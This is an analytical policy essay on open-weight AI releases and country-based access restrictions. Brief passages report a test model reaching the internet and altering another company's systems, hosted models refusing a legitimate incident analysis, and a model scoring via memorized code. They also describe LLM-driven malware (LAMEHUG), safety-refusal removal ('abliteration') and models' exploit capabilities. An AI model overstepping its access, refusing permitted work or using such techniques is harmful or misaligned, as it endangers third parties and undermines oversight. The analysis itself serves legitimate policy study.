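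In March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks and defence, that was integrated with "DeepSeek and other large models" and provided "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes this notice and another that sought a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. Both are good evidence of what PLA units wanted to buy, but a unit can advertise for something that no supplier delivers, or that doesn't work on delivery. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had filled a 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs. Within the PLA, some powerful institutions back DeepSeek and others doubt its usefulness.

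Norinco's P60 sounds more like a finished product. The company unveiled it in February 2025 as a vehicle that could do combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes it as "powered by DeepSeek". That phrase doesn't specify whether the model steers the vehicle, plans its route or only takes instructions from its operators. Communist Party officials promoted the vehicle as a showcase, so they had a reason to play up the model's role.

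The Decoder's *Reuters* summarises a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement documents in which Chinese military institutions planned to use DeepSeek and Qwen for drone swarms, robot dogs and battlefield analysis. *Artificial Eyes*, by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, judges it "very likely" that the PLA has used both Chinese models and foreign ones, including models from Meta, OpenAI and the volunteer research collaboration BigScience, for military intelligence work. Much of its evidence comes from patent applications, which can describe systems that nobody has built.

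LAMEHUG is the only case in the table in which a state's hackers probably used an open-weight model in a real operation. On July 10, 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found emails to government authorities carrying a file disguised as a ministry document. The file contained LAMEHUG, a program that sent written descriptions of tasks to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, received computer commands in return, and ran them on the victim's machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the commands gathered basic information about the infected computer, among other things. Some copies posed as an AI image generator, and one that Splunk analysed accepted requests for pictures while the malicious part ran in the background.

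CERT-UA attributed the campaign to APT28 with moderate confidence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. APT28 is a hacking group linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU.

The hackers gained little from using the model, because a programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, IBM's security researchers argued that a model lets attackers change tactics during a break-in without sending a new program, and may make the malware harder for security software to recognise. That could become important, but the hackers had fixed LAMEHUG's task descriptions in advance, so the model had little room to adapt to what it found.

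### Would a condition have denied access?

A condition based on location, ownership or service to a state would have formally excluded the Academy of Military Science, but Meta's licence already banned military use, and the ChatBIT researchers ignored it. A geofence would hardly have slowed them down. Even if Meta had managed to keep every copy out of China, they could have started from a Chinese model. Alibaba had published a Qwen model of similar size, with 14 billion parameters, in September 2023, nine months before their paper.

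In the DeepSeek cases, only DeepSeek could have imposed a condition, and it seems unlikely that it would have refused its own country's army. A US State Department spokesperson said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, CTech reported, though that is an accusation from a rival government. China also wants to depend less on Western technology, a goal Beijing calls "algorithmic sovereignty", so an American lab that barred the PLA would be withholding something the PLA is already trying to do without.

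Even a lab that could enforce a ban on military users would have trouble identifying them. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* divided the companies and institutes that won the PLA's AI-related contracts into three categories, and firms that reported no state ownership won the most contracts, 764. Two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, and many advertise technology for both civilian and military customers. When such a firm downloads a model, it may not yet have a military customer. The study also found that research institutions with no well-documented ties to the defence sector had won contracts for products with clear military uses.

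LAMEHUG sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, so a condition on downloads wouldn't have applied to it. A geofence against Russia wouldn't have blocked the requests either, because they came from infected computers in Ukraine. But as the host, Hugging Face could cut off the accounts the malware was using.

### Calculating the delay

Since a condition rarely keeps a file out for good, the useful question is how long it keeps it out. Let L be the time from release until the file leaks to the excluded recipient, and S the time until that recipient can get an equal model elsewhere. The delay gained is the shorter of the two:

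delay = min(L, S)

A model counts as "equal" if it serves the recipient's purpose equally well. If an equal model is already available when the lab publishes, S and the delay are both zero.

Meta's first LLaMA leaked after about one week (L), which limited the delay to about one week. The delay would have been the same whether a rival lab needed four months or four years to publish something as good, because the delay is the shorter of the two times.

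Withholding Claude Mythos Preview delayed access to its capabilities until a substitute appeared. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders access but kept the weights on its own servers, and no leak is publicly known. Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.3 around August 28. If the two models count as equal, S and the delay were both 143 days. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview.

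Whether the models are equal depends on the test. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) gives Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Out of 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 50 and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap small enough to be chance. In a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview 165 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many security tests. By that measure, GLM-5.3 was still a slightly worse substitute, and some of the delay continued after August.

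An open lab could hardly have achieved the same delay, because its recipients hold the file. The chance of a leak grows with their number, so the two times can be combined. Take the invented 0.5% chance of leaking from the earlier discussion of downloads, and suppose that it applies to each recipient each year. With N recipients acting independently and a leak rate r per recipient per year, the expected delay in years is:

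(1 − e^(−rNS)) / (rN)

If an equal model will appear after five months, the expected delay is 4.9 months with 20 recipients, 2.1 months with a thousand, and less than two hours with a million. With few recipients, the delay depends mostly on when competitors release an equal model, while in a popular release the leak comes first almost regardless of what competitors do.

### How soon does an equal model appear?

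The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

AISI tested open models on short tasks and in simulated networks. On the 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. One of the simulated networks, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI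 considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Two other estimates differ mainly because the groups count differently. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, while Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind. Epoch counted back from October, when it published, to the closed models of March and April with similar scores. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August gives four to five months, close to CAISI's figure. The gap is smallest on the day a strong open model comes out and then widens until the next one. By October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch's index, 11 points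 above GLM-5.3.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. So AISI's finding that the gap in hacking had narrowed doesn't mean open models were catching up at everything.

These figures measure the gap between open and closed models, but a lab planning an open release needs to know the gap between its own model and the best open model from anyone else. Most American open labs are not ahead of the Chinese ones. If such an American lab published a model slightly weaker than GLM-5.3 at finding flaws and barred the Beijing institute from it, the ban would not delay the institute's search for flaws. An open lab gains four to seven months only if it publishes a model as strong as the best closed ones and the file doesn't leak first. Even then, the delay might be shorter than past gaps suggest, because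 rival labs could download the new model and learn from it.

The best open model can change quickly, as it did in the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test in which Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the benchmark's most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack, Kimi K3 on average got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

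GLM-5.3 followed a month later. Baptista and Chen wrote for Reuters that Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. The test gives credit for intermediate steps, so these scores are much higher than the share of complete successes. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. But Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws planted in open source code, and found that it had used code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. The model might therefore be less useful to a military service attacking private software than its scores suggest.

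Z.ai made this advance without training a new model from scratch. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3* has the same base as GLM-5.2, which came out only two months earlier, and every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main, most expensive stage. This matters to any lab that hopes its lead will last because rivals lack chips, since a rival with a good base model may need far less computing power to catch up.

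American officials explain the speed of Chinese progress differently. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. If Chinese labs depended on distillation, American companies could lengthen S by protecting their hosted models better. Uren reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI would gain from that explanation. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks the importance of distillation is overstated.

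### How widely people use the substitutes

Adoption figures help show whether a substitute is good enough in practice, but the two most common ones measure different things. OpenRouter counts the traffic that passes through its service to hosted models. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 was among its ten most used models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), and by August Chinese models made up most of the top ten. OpenRouter's users could have switched to an American model by changing a setting, so their choice is some evidence of the Chinese models' quality for the price. OpenRouter doesn't count anyone who runs a model privately or buys access directly from its developer.

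Small models dominate Hugging Face's count of file downloads, and an automated system that fetches the same file every day can add to the total each time. The count doesn't show whether anyone ran the model. Neither Hugging Face's count nor OpenRouter's measures use by states. If the Beijing institute downloads Kimi K3 once and runs it for a year on its own machines, it adds one download to Hugging Face's count and nothing to OpenRouter's.

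Price doesn't prevent substitution either. AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Governments have adopted the substitutes for civilian work too. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese local governments began using DeepSeek within two months of the release of its R1 model in January 2025, although many lacked the computing power to go further. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) gives examples from other countries. Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately built on both American and Chinese models. Sharma expects switching to become harder as engineers and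 software accumulate around one country's models. At present, a ministry that was denied an American model could move to a Chinese one within months.

### When denial could matter

A condition is most likely to make a difference when a lab is alone at the open frontier. Moonshot was in roughly that position on hacking between July 27 and about August 28. If it had barred Russian users from Kimi K3 and no copy had leaked, a Russian service would have waited 32 days for GLM-5.3, a stronger model for hacking. Until then it would have had to use GLM-5.2, which on average stalled at step 11 of the simulated attack.

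A month's delay could help if defenders used it. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public in the source code but hadn't yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers could use a delay to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. But the million-recipient calculation applies to any popular model, and Moonshot would have had to give Kimi K3 to very few people to keep it from Russia for a month.

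Being denied such a model also hurts a state with a capable intelligence service less than it hurts other attackers, because the state already employs people who can write these attacks. At $1,000 per attack, the model matters more to a small criminal group without such people. A condition aimed at governments would miss that group unless it was based in an excluded country.

The case for restricting release is stronger for a specialised model that has no substitute. Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul analysed thousands of PLA procurement requests and found that the PLA has tested AI for tracking ships and finding targets at sea, according to The Decoder's summary. A university group in Norway might, for example, train a model to identify ships in satellite radar images, using harbour records that no other lab has. General models like Kimi K3 couldn't replace it, and a rival would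 first have to collect similar records, which might take three years. If the group shared the model with only 20 coastguards and research institutes, the expected delay would be about two years and seven months at the same leak rate as before.

Most of that delay comes from scarce data and the small number of recipients. If the group posted the weights publicly with a geofence against China, L would probably fall to days and the harbour records would no longer protect anything. The group would also have to consider whether the PLA could use the model as it stands. A model trained on fishing boats and ferries near Norway might perform poorly on warships in the South China Sea.

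### The same choice in China

Chinese labs now publish the strongest open models, so they have to decide whether to let foreign states have them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Vetted security partners tested it during the delay. Z.ai then published the weights for everyone, with no exclusions by country. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have instead made registration a lasting condition for their most capable hacking models.

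Beijing may not leave such decisions to the labs. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might conclude, like the United States, that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. China's draft export catalogue, which would restrict technology for finding software flaws, is a step in that direction.

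How much a Chinese lab could delay a state by withholding a model depends on the state. American agencies can use American closed models that are months ahead of anything Z.ai or Moonshot has published, so excluding them would not delay them. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. A Russian or Iranian service has no comparable models at home and can't count on access to American ones. If all the leading Chinese labs withheld their next models from such a service, it might have to wait until an American or European lab published something as good.

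## Is it right to exclude recipients by country, and who bears the cost?

A lab has a good moral reason not to help a repressive government, but that only weakly justifies excluding a whole country from an open release. Country restrictions mostly stop students, hobbyists and independent developers, and similar restrictions in software projects have also hurt their colleagues in other countries. Critics expect greater harm, especially to lower-income countries, but this is still mostly prediction.

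### The case for refusing

Suppose an American lab learns that a military institute in Beijing wants to use the lab's next model to identify protesters in surveillance footage. If the lab hands over the weights anyway, it has taken part in the repression. Most people would blame the lab even if the institute could have gone to another supplier, just as they would blame a locksmith who knowingly opened a house for a burglar. This complicity argument concerns the lab's own conduct as well as the outcome.

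In a statement for Anthropic on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. Someone who shares that fear may think a lab should accept considerable inconvenience to avoid even a small chance of helping those governments.

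A lab that publicly refuses to supply a government also shows that government's victims that somebody objects, and makes it easier for employees at other labs to object too. A country restriction could have this expressive value even if the lab couldn't enforce it.

Another argument for exclusion is reciprocity. Courts enforce a lab's contracts, public universities train its staff, and police and soldiers protect it. In return for these benefits, the lab arguably has a duty not to arm a state that threatens the society providing them.

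The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic itself sells models for American government and defence work. The firm concludes that Anthropic's worry must be about capability in "the wrong state's hands", and considers this an argument about policy, not safety. A defender of exclusion can accept this and still hold that a government restrained by voters and courts deserves more trust than one that isn't. But a lab that applied this principle consistently would have to exclude some of its own country's allies, and perhaps some domestic police forces too.

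### Does it matter if the institute can go elsewhere?

A lab is most clearly complicit in misuse when it chose the recipient. In an open release it doesn't choose recipients, and knows only that some of them will work for repressive governments. It can be just as sure that others will be fraudsters and stalkers in its own country. If foreseeing misuse by unknown people makes a lab complicit, that is a reason not to publish the model at all, and excluding some countries addresses only part of the problem. On a more moderate view, the lab must reduce the risks it can easily reduce, so the case for excluding countries depends on whether it works and whom it burdens.

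The usual reply to the complicity argument is that refusal makes no difference, because the institute can download a comparable Chinese model such as Qwen. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case, in which George, a chemist who badly needs work, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams argued that this doesn't settle what George should do, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. In the same way, the existence of Qwen wouldn't excuse a lab that helped the institute.

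The "no difference" reply also fails for groups of labs. If five labs publish equally good models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change nothing, but if all five withdrew theirs, the institute would have none to choose from. This is a good reason for labs to refuse together when all the capable ones might join in. At present, most leading open labs are Chinese and unlikely to refuse their own army, so an American lab that refuses is not contributing to a joint effort that could succeed.

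Williams's point doesn't depend on success, so this problem doesn't defeat it, but it fits an open release badly for another reason. George can stay out of the weapons laboratory, but a lab that posts its weights and forbids the institute to use them can't stay out of the institute's work, because the institute will probably get the file anyway. To stay out, the lab would have to withhold the weights from nearly everyone.

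Substitute models also weaken the case against exclusion. If the institute loses little because it can use Qwen, the Chinese doctoral student in Toronto loses little too, at least in access to a working model. The student is still insulted, and the lab still loses the student as a critic and collaborator. Exclusion can do more good and more harm when the lab's model is much better than the alternatives.

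### The case against sorting people by country

When GitHub opened its private and paid features to developers in Syria, it repeated a principle it had adopted more than four years earlier: "All developers should be free to use GitHub, no matter where they live." This is a universalist view, on which a person's claim to share in knowledge doesn't depend on which country they live in. Universalists can still accept a lab withholding a dangerous model from everyone, because doing so doesn't treat anyone as a lesser kind of person.

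A nationality rule is the hardest to defend. People don't choose the country they are born in and can't easily change their citizenship, so the rule holds a student in Toronto responsible for a government they may have left to escape. Citizenship is also a poor guide to intent. Suppose 20,000 Chinese nationals want a model and 20 of them work for the military. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A ban would exclude 19,980 people who don't work for the military. If half of the 20 got a copy some other way, the ban would stop only 10 military users, which is one for every 1,998 other people it excluded.

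A small burden on 1,998 people is worth accepting if the rule stops someone who would otherwise have been able to commit a massacre. But the military users who could do the most harm are also best able to get around the rule, so the ten people it stops are likely to be the least dangerous of the 20.

Rules based on location avoid judging people by their citizenship, but they can burden dissidents. A journalist in Minsk may want an open-weight model because it runs on a laptop, so no company has a record of the questions. If a lab blocks downloads from Belarus, the journalist has to find a VPN, which may attract attention, or ask a friend abroad for a copy. A ministry facing the same block can send an employee to another country or use a front company.

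Excluding a country can also alienate people the lab didn't mean to target. The Wire China reports that the fallout from the NeurIPS rule on sanctioned institutions continued after the organisers reversed it, and that some Chinese scientists declined invitations to help oversee the review of new papers. Few, if any, of these scientists were intended targets of the sanctions.

Science also depends on criticism from people who have no reason to be polite, and open weights let outsiders find faults and publish improved versions. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared developers' official open models with versions that other people had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Chinese developers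 had also adopted American open models extensively. An American lab that shut them out would lose some of those improvements, and Chinese researchers would have fewer chances to find its mistakes.

### What restrictions have cost so far

Nobody seems to have studied an open-weight release that excluded a country to keep the model from an adversary. The closest evidence comes from open source software, and that evidence is better for some harms than for others.

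| Cost | Who bears it | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stop contributing | People in restricted countries | Measured on GitHub, from a biased sample |
| Projects lose contributors and their work | Colleagues in any country | Documented in particular cases |
| Checking applicants and paying for legal advice | The lab, especially a small one | Predicted, with no published figures |
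| Less access to capable models | Lower-income countries | Predicted |
| Users move to Chinese models | American and European labs | Correlations only |

In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in places under broad American sanctions, including Iran, Syria, Cuba and Crimea. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that the restrictions depended on where developers were located or resident and were "not based on nationality or heritage". Affected developers lost private repositories and some other services but could still use and contribute to public projects. GitHub restored full service in Iran in January 2021, after working for more than two years to get a licence from the US government.

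Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, followed 5,743 developers who gave Iran as their location and had joined before the restrictions. About 34% stopped contributing while the restrictions lasted, and about 96% of those came back afterwards. However, the sample excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, so most people who left for good would be missing from it. The true share who stopped was therefore probably higher than 34%, and the share who returned was probably lower than 96%. The study also can't show how many would have stopped without the restrictions. Still, about a third is a large share for a restriction that left public projects open.

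In Syria, by contrast, GitHub widened access in the last quarter of 2025, and its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) shows strong growth in the number of Syrian developers from that quarter. The United States was relaxing sanctions and export controls on Syria at the time, so GitHub's change may explain only part of the growth.

Restrictions can also damage projects in other countries. In 2022 GitHub suspended some Russian accounts, and a project that had relied on them lost those users' proposed changes, bug reports and comments, according to *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022). GitHub had not warned the project's maintainers, but it later restored the material.

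The best-known case concerns Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In October 2024 its leaders removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers, the people who review changes to particular parts of the code. The only public reason they gave at first was "various compliance requirements". Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, defended the decision and attributed the criticism to Russian "troll factories", according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*. Alexander Pevzner, a programmer in Moscow who had used Linux for about 30 years and had helped make printers and scanners work with it, was among those who wrote in afterwards.

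The rule behind the removals concerned maintainers' employers, not their nationality. James Bottomley (2024), a senior Linux developer, apologised to one of the removed maintainers for how the project had handled the matter and summarised its legal advice. A person could not be a listed maintainer if their employer was under American sanctions or was owned by a company that was. But kirr (2024), in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, searched the maintainers file before and after the change and found that every address ending in .ru had gone. Another commenter pointed out that millions of ordinary Russians have a mail.ru address, which doesn't identify their employer. Most of the 11 reportedly worked for sanctioned organisations, but by early November the project had reinstated at least one.

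These removals limited who could help develop Linux, but anyone could still download it. The guidance that followed also restricted the kind of criticism science depends on. According to a developer's summary in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?* (2025), a maintainer may accept a change from a sanctioned organisation but may not ask for more details or suggest how to improve it.

### What would a country rule cost a small lab?

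Restricting releases by country would include getting legal advice, screening applicants, hearing appeals and keeping records secure. American sanctions lists alone contain more than 17,000 entries, according to Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries*. A company the size of Meta can give this work to its lawyers, but a volunteer collective may have none. No one seems to have published a figure for what the work would cost a small open lab.

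Suppose 5,000 people apply for a model and 2% share a name with someone on a sanctions list. Staff would have to investigate 100 matches, nearly all false. At half an hour each, that would take 50 hours per release, and the lab would need to check again whenever the lists changed. The Linux Foundation offers free guidance in *US OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration* (2025), but volunteers still have to apply it to particular people.

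The larger burden may fall on applicants. A lab that admits a sanctioned user risks a penalty, while one that rejects an innocent user usually risks only a complaint, so cautious volunteers will tend to exclude too many people. Even NeurIPS and the Linux project, which have far more experience with international collaboration than a new AI lab would, at first imposed broader restrictions than they had to.

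### Lower-income countries

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that open weights are one of the main ways for poorer countries to build AI systems. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a global count of public cloud data centres. Only 30 countries had any with the chips needed for advanced AI, and China and the United States together had almost as many of these centres as all other countries combined. A university without such chips can't train a large model, but it can download a small one and adapt it to a local language on ordinary machines.

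Gomes predicts that if governments or labs restrict access without offering an alternative, users will turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. This is a forecast, unlike the figures on chips, which are measurements. Gomes supports it mainly with evidence about smuggled chips and about employees who use AI tools their employers have banned. Neither shows what would happen to a hospital in Kenya that lost access to an American model.

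Research papers give mixed evidence of how much poorer countries rely on open weights. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025. Among papers from the Global South that used or built on an AI model, the share that relied on models available only through a provider's interface rose from 0.4% to 10.0%, the highest of any group of countries. The other 90% did not depend on such models alone. Published papers also reveal little about start-ups, schools and ministries, which may have less money for subscriptions than funded researchers do. Bright Simons, an AI expert at a think tank in Ghana, said in *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* that Africans who can't afford expensive systems have to choose between Llama and Chinese models, though Simons also mentioned small models made in Africa.

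The effect on poor countries depends on whether a lab lists the countries it bars or the ones it admits. An American lab that barred only China and Russia wouldn't directly deny anything to Kenya, but one that admitted only users from allied countries would exclude most poor countries, even though it had no objection to them.

### Do restrictions push users towards Chinese models?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that the Chinese service DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. American services face restrictions in all three countries. DeepSeek's share in North America and Europe was low. This fits the claim that people who can't get American AI use Chinese AI instead.

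The evidence doesn't prove the claim, because DeepSeek's chatbot is also free and needs no credit card. ClickOrlando (2026) adds that DeepSeek was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies in many places, and that few people in Belarus and Cuba used AI at all. The estimates cover chatbot users, not developers who download weights. Microsoft also sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek.

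*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) examined which models scientists use in their research, based on 21 million articles up to June 2026. Among papers that relied on a single family of models, Qwen's share reached 22.0% in 2026, while Llama's fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year. After adjustment for other differences between papers, researchers at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models in 37.1% of papers, compared with 9.2% for researchers with no visible link to China. Meta's licence doesn't exclude China, so a ban on downloading Llama can't explain the change. Better Chinese models probably explain much of it, but the absence of the leading American hosted services from China may have contributed.

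Jin and colleagues come closest to measuring a response to American policy. They found that around major policy announcements, the rate at which Chinese developers copied language-model projects on GitHub to work on them rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. Most of the announcements concerned advanced chips, and other events at the same time may have affected the result. The finding makes it plausible that a ban on American weights would strengthen China's open models, but nobody has measured that directly.

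### An American company that needed a Chinese model

Sharing weights across borders helped Hugging Face analyse a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models. Leading hosted models had refused to analyse the attack, so the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the company could keep its logs, which contained stolen passwords and access keys, on its own machines.

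Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes the incident as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Hugging Face earns its money from open models, so Delangue has an interest in that conclusion. The company was more careful in its own account, adding that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

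The case shows a weakness in the argument from reciprocity. If an American lab owes it to its society to keep models from Chinese institutions, Z.ai may owe it to Chinese society to keep GLM-5.2 from American companies. Hugging Face would then have needed another open model. It might have managed with Nemotron 3 Ultra, which the American company Nvidia had released in June, but that model scored 47.7 on a general index, compared with 53.9 for China's Kimi K2.6. The benefit of cross-border access was therefore the difference between the best Chinese model for the job and the best alternative. Nobody has measured that difference, but even a modest one could matter a lot during an intrusion.

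### The industry letter and the interests behind it

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the military software company Palantir, published a letter defending open weights on July 24, 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2 and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. It appeared four days after reports that the US government was again considering a ban on Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026).

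Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let defenders match attackers who already use advanced AI. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", but offer no data to support the prediction that restrictions would drive innovation overseas.

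Most of the signatories would gain if this advice prevailed. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it benefits from every new model. Cloud companies rent out the machines, software firms get cheaper models to build on, and Meta and Mistral already publish weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position. But Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic, which also sells access, did not sign. These interests are a reason to check the signatories' claims, particularly the claim that openness favours defenders, but they don't make the claims false.

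Amodei agreed with much of the letter and denied ever wanting a ban on open weights. He disagreed mainly about defence, arguing that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute, so giving the model to everyone could favour the attacker.

Neither side proposed restricting downloads by the recipient's country. The signatories defended open weights as a source of American strength. They did not claim that a developer in Tehran has as much right to them as one in Texas. Amodei considered open release irrelevant to the danger from authoritarian governments, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese lab trained in secret and gave only to the army. Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release, whichever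 country they come from.

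## What could labs use instead of country?

A lab worried about misuse can change the model or delay publishing it instead of sorting recipients by country. It can also choose recipients by what they need the model for and how well they would guard it. These measures work against criminals in the lab's own country as well as against a military institute in Beijing. Their main weakness is that most of them depend on what other labs publish.

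### Testing before release

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, above which a lab won't publish a model's weights. To apply one, the lab picks a danger, such as help with breaking into computers, and measures how much the model can do. It has to test a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

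Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 and deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. The company published the weights after concluding that they posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models. People have since posted hundreds of "abliterated" versions, with the refusals removed, but OpenAI's test had at least allowed for that kind of change.

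A lab that judges a release by comparing it with existing models can miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose five labs in turn each publish a model 5% better at some dangerous task than the best one available. Each can truthfully call its own step small, but the last model is about 28% better than the one they started from. A lab can avoid this by tying its threshold to a real outcome, such as whether beginners who use the model can finish a task that beginners without it fail. These tests take longer and cost more.

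A threshold also binds only the lab that adopts it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without presenting comparable tests. Their models may well have been safe to release, but outsiders had no common standard to judge them by.

Outside testers can't fill the gap unless somebody has agreed to act on their results. On July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. Its safeguards had not stopped it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. They also found it well below the best American models, so Moonshot's decision to publish on schedule was not obviously wrong. But nobody had said beforehand what result would be bad enough to stop the release.

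HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the threat of immediate export controls backs the American government's voluntary reviews of advanced models. The reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers this a mistake. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the successor less strictly just because its weights will be public.

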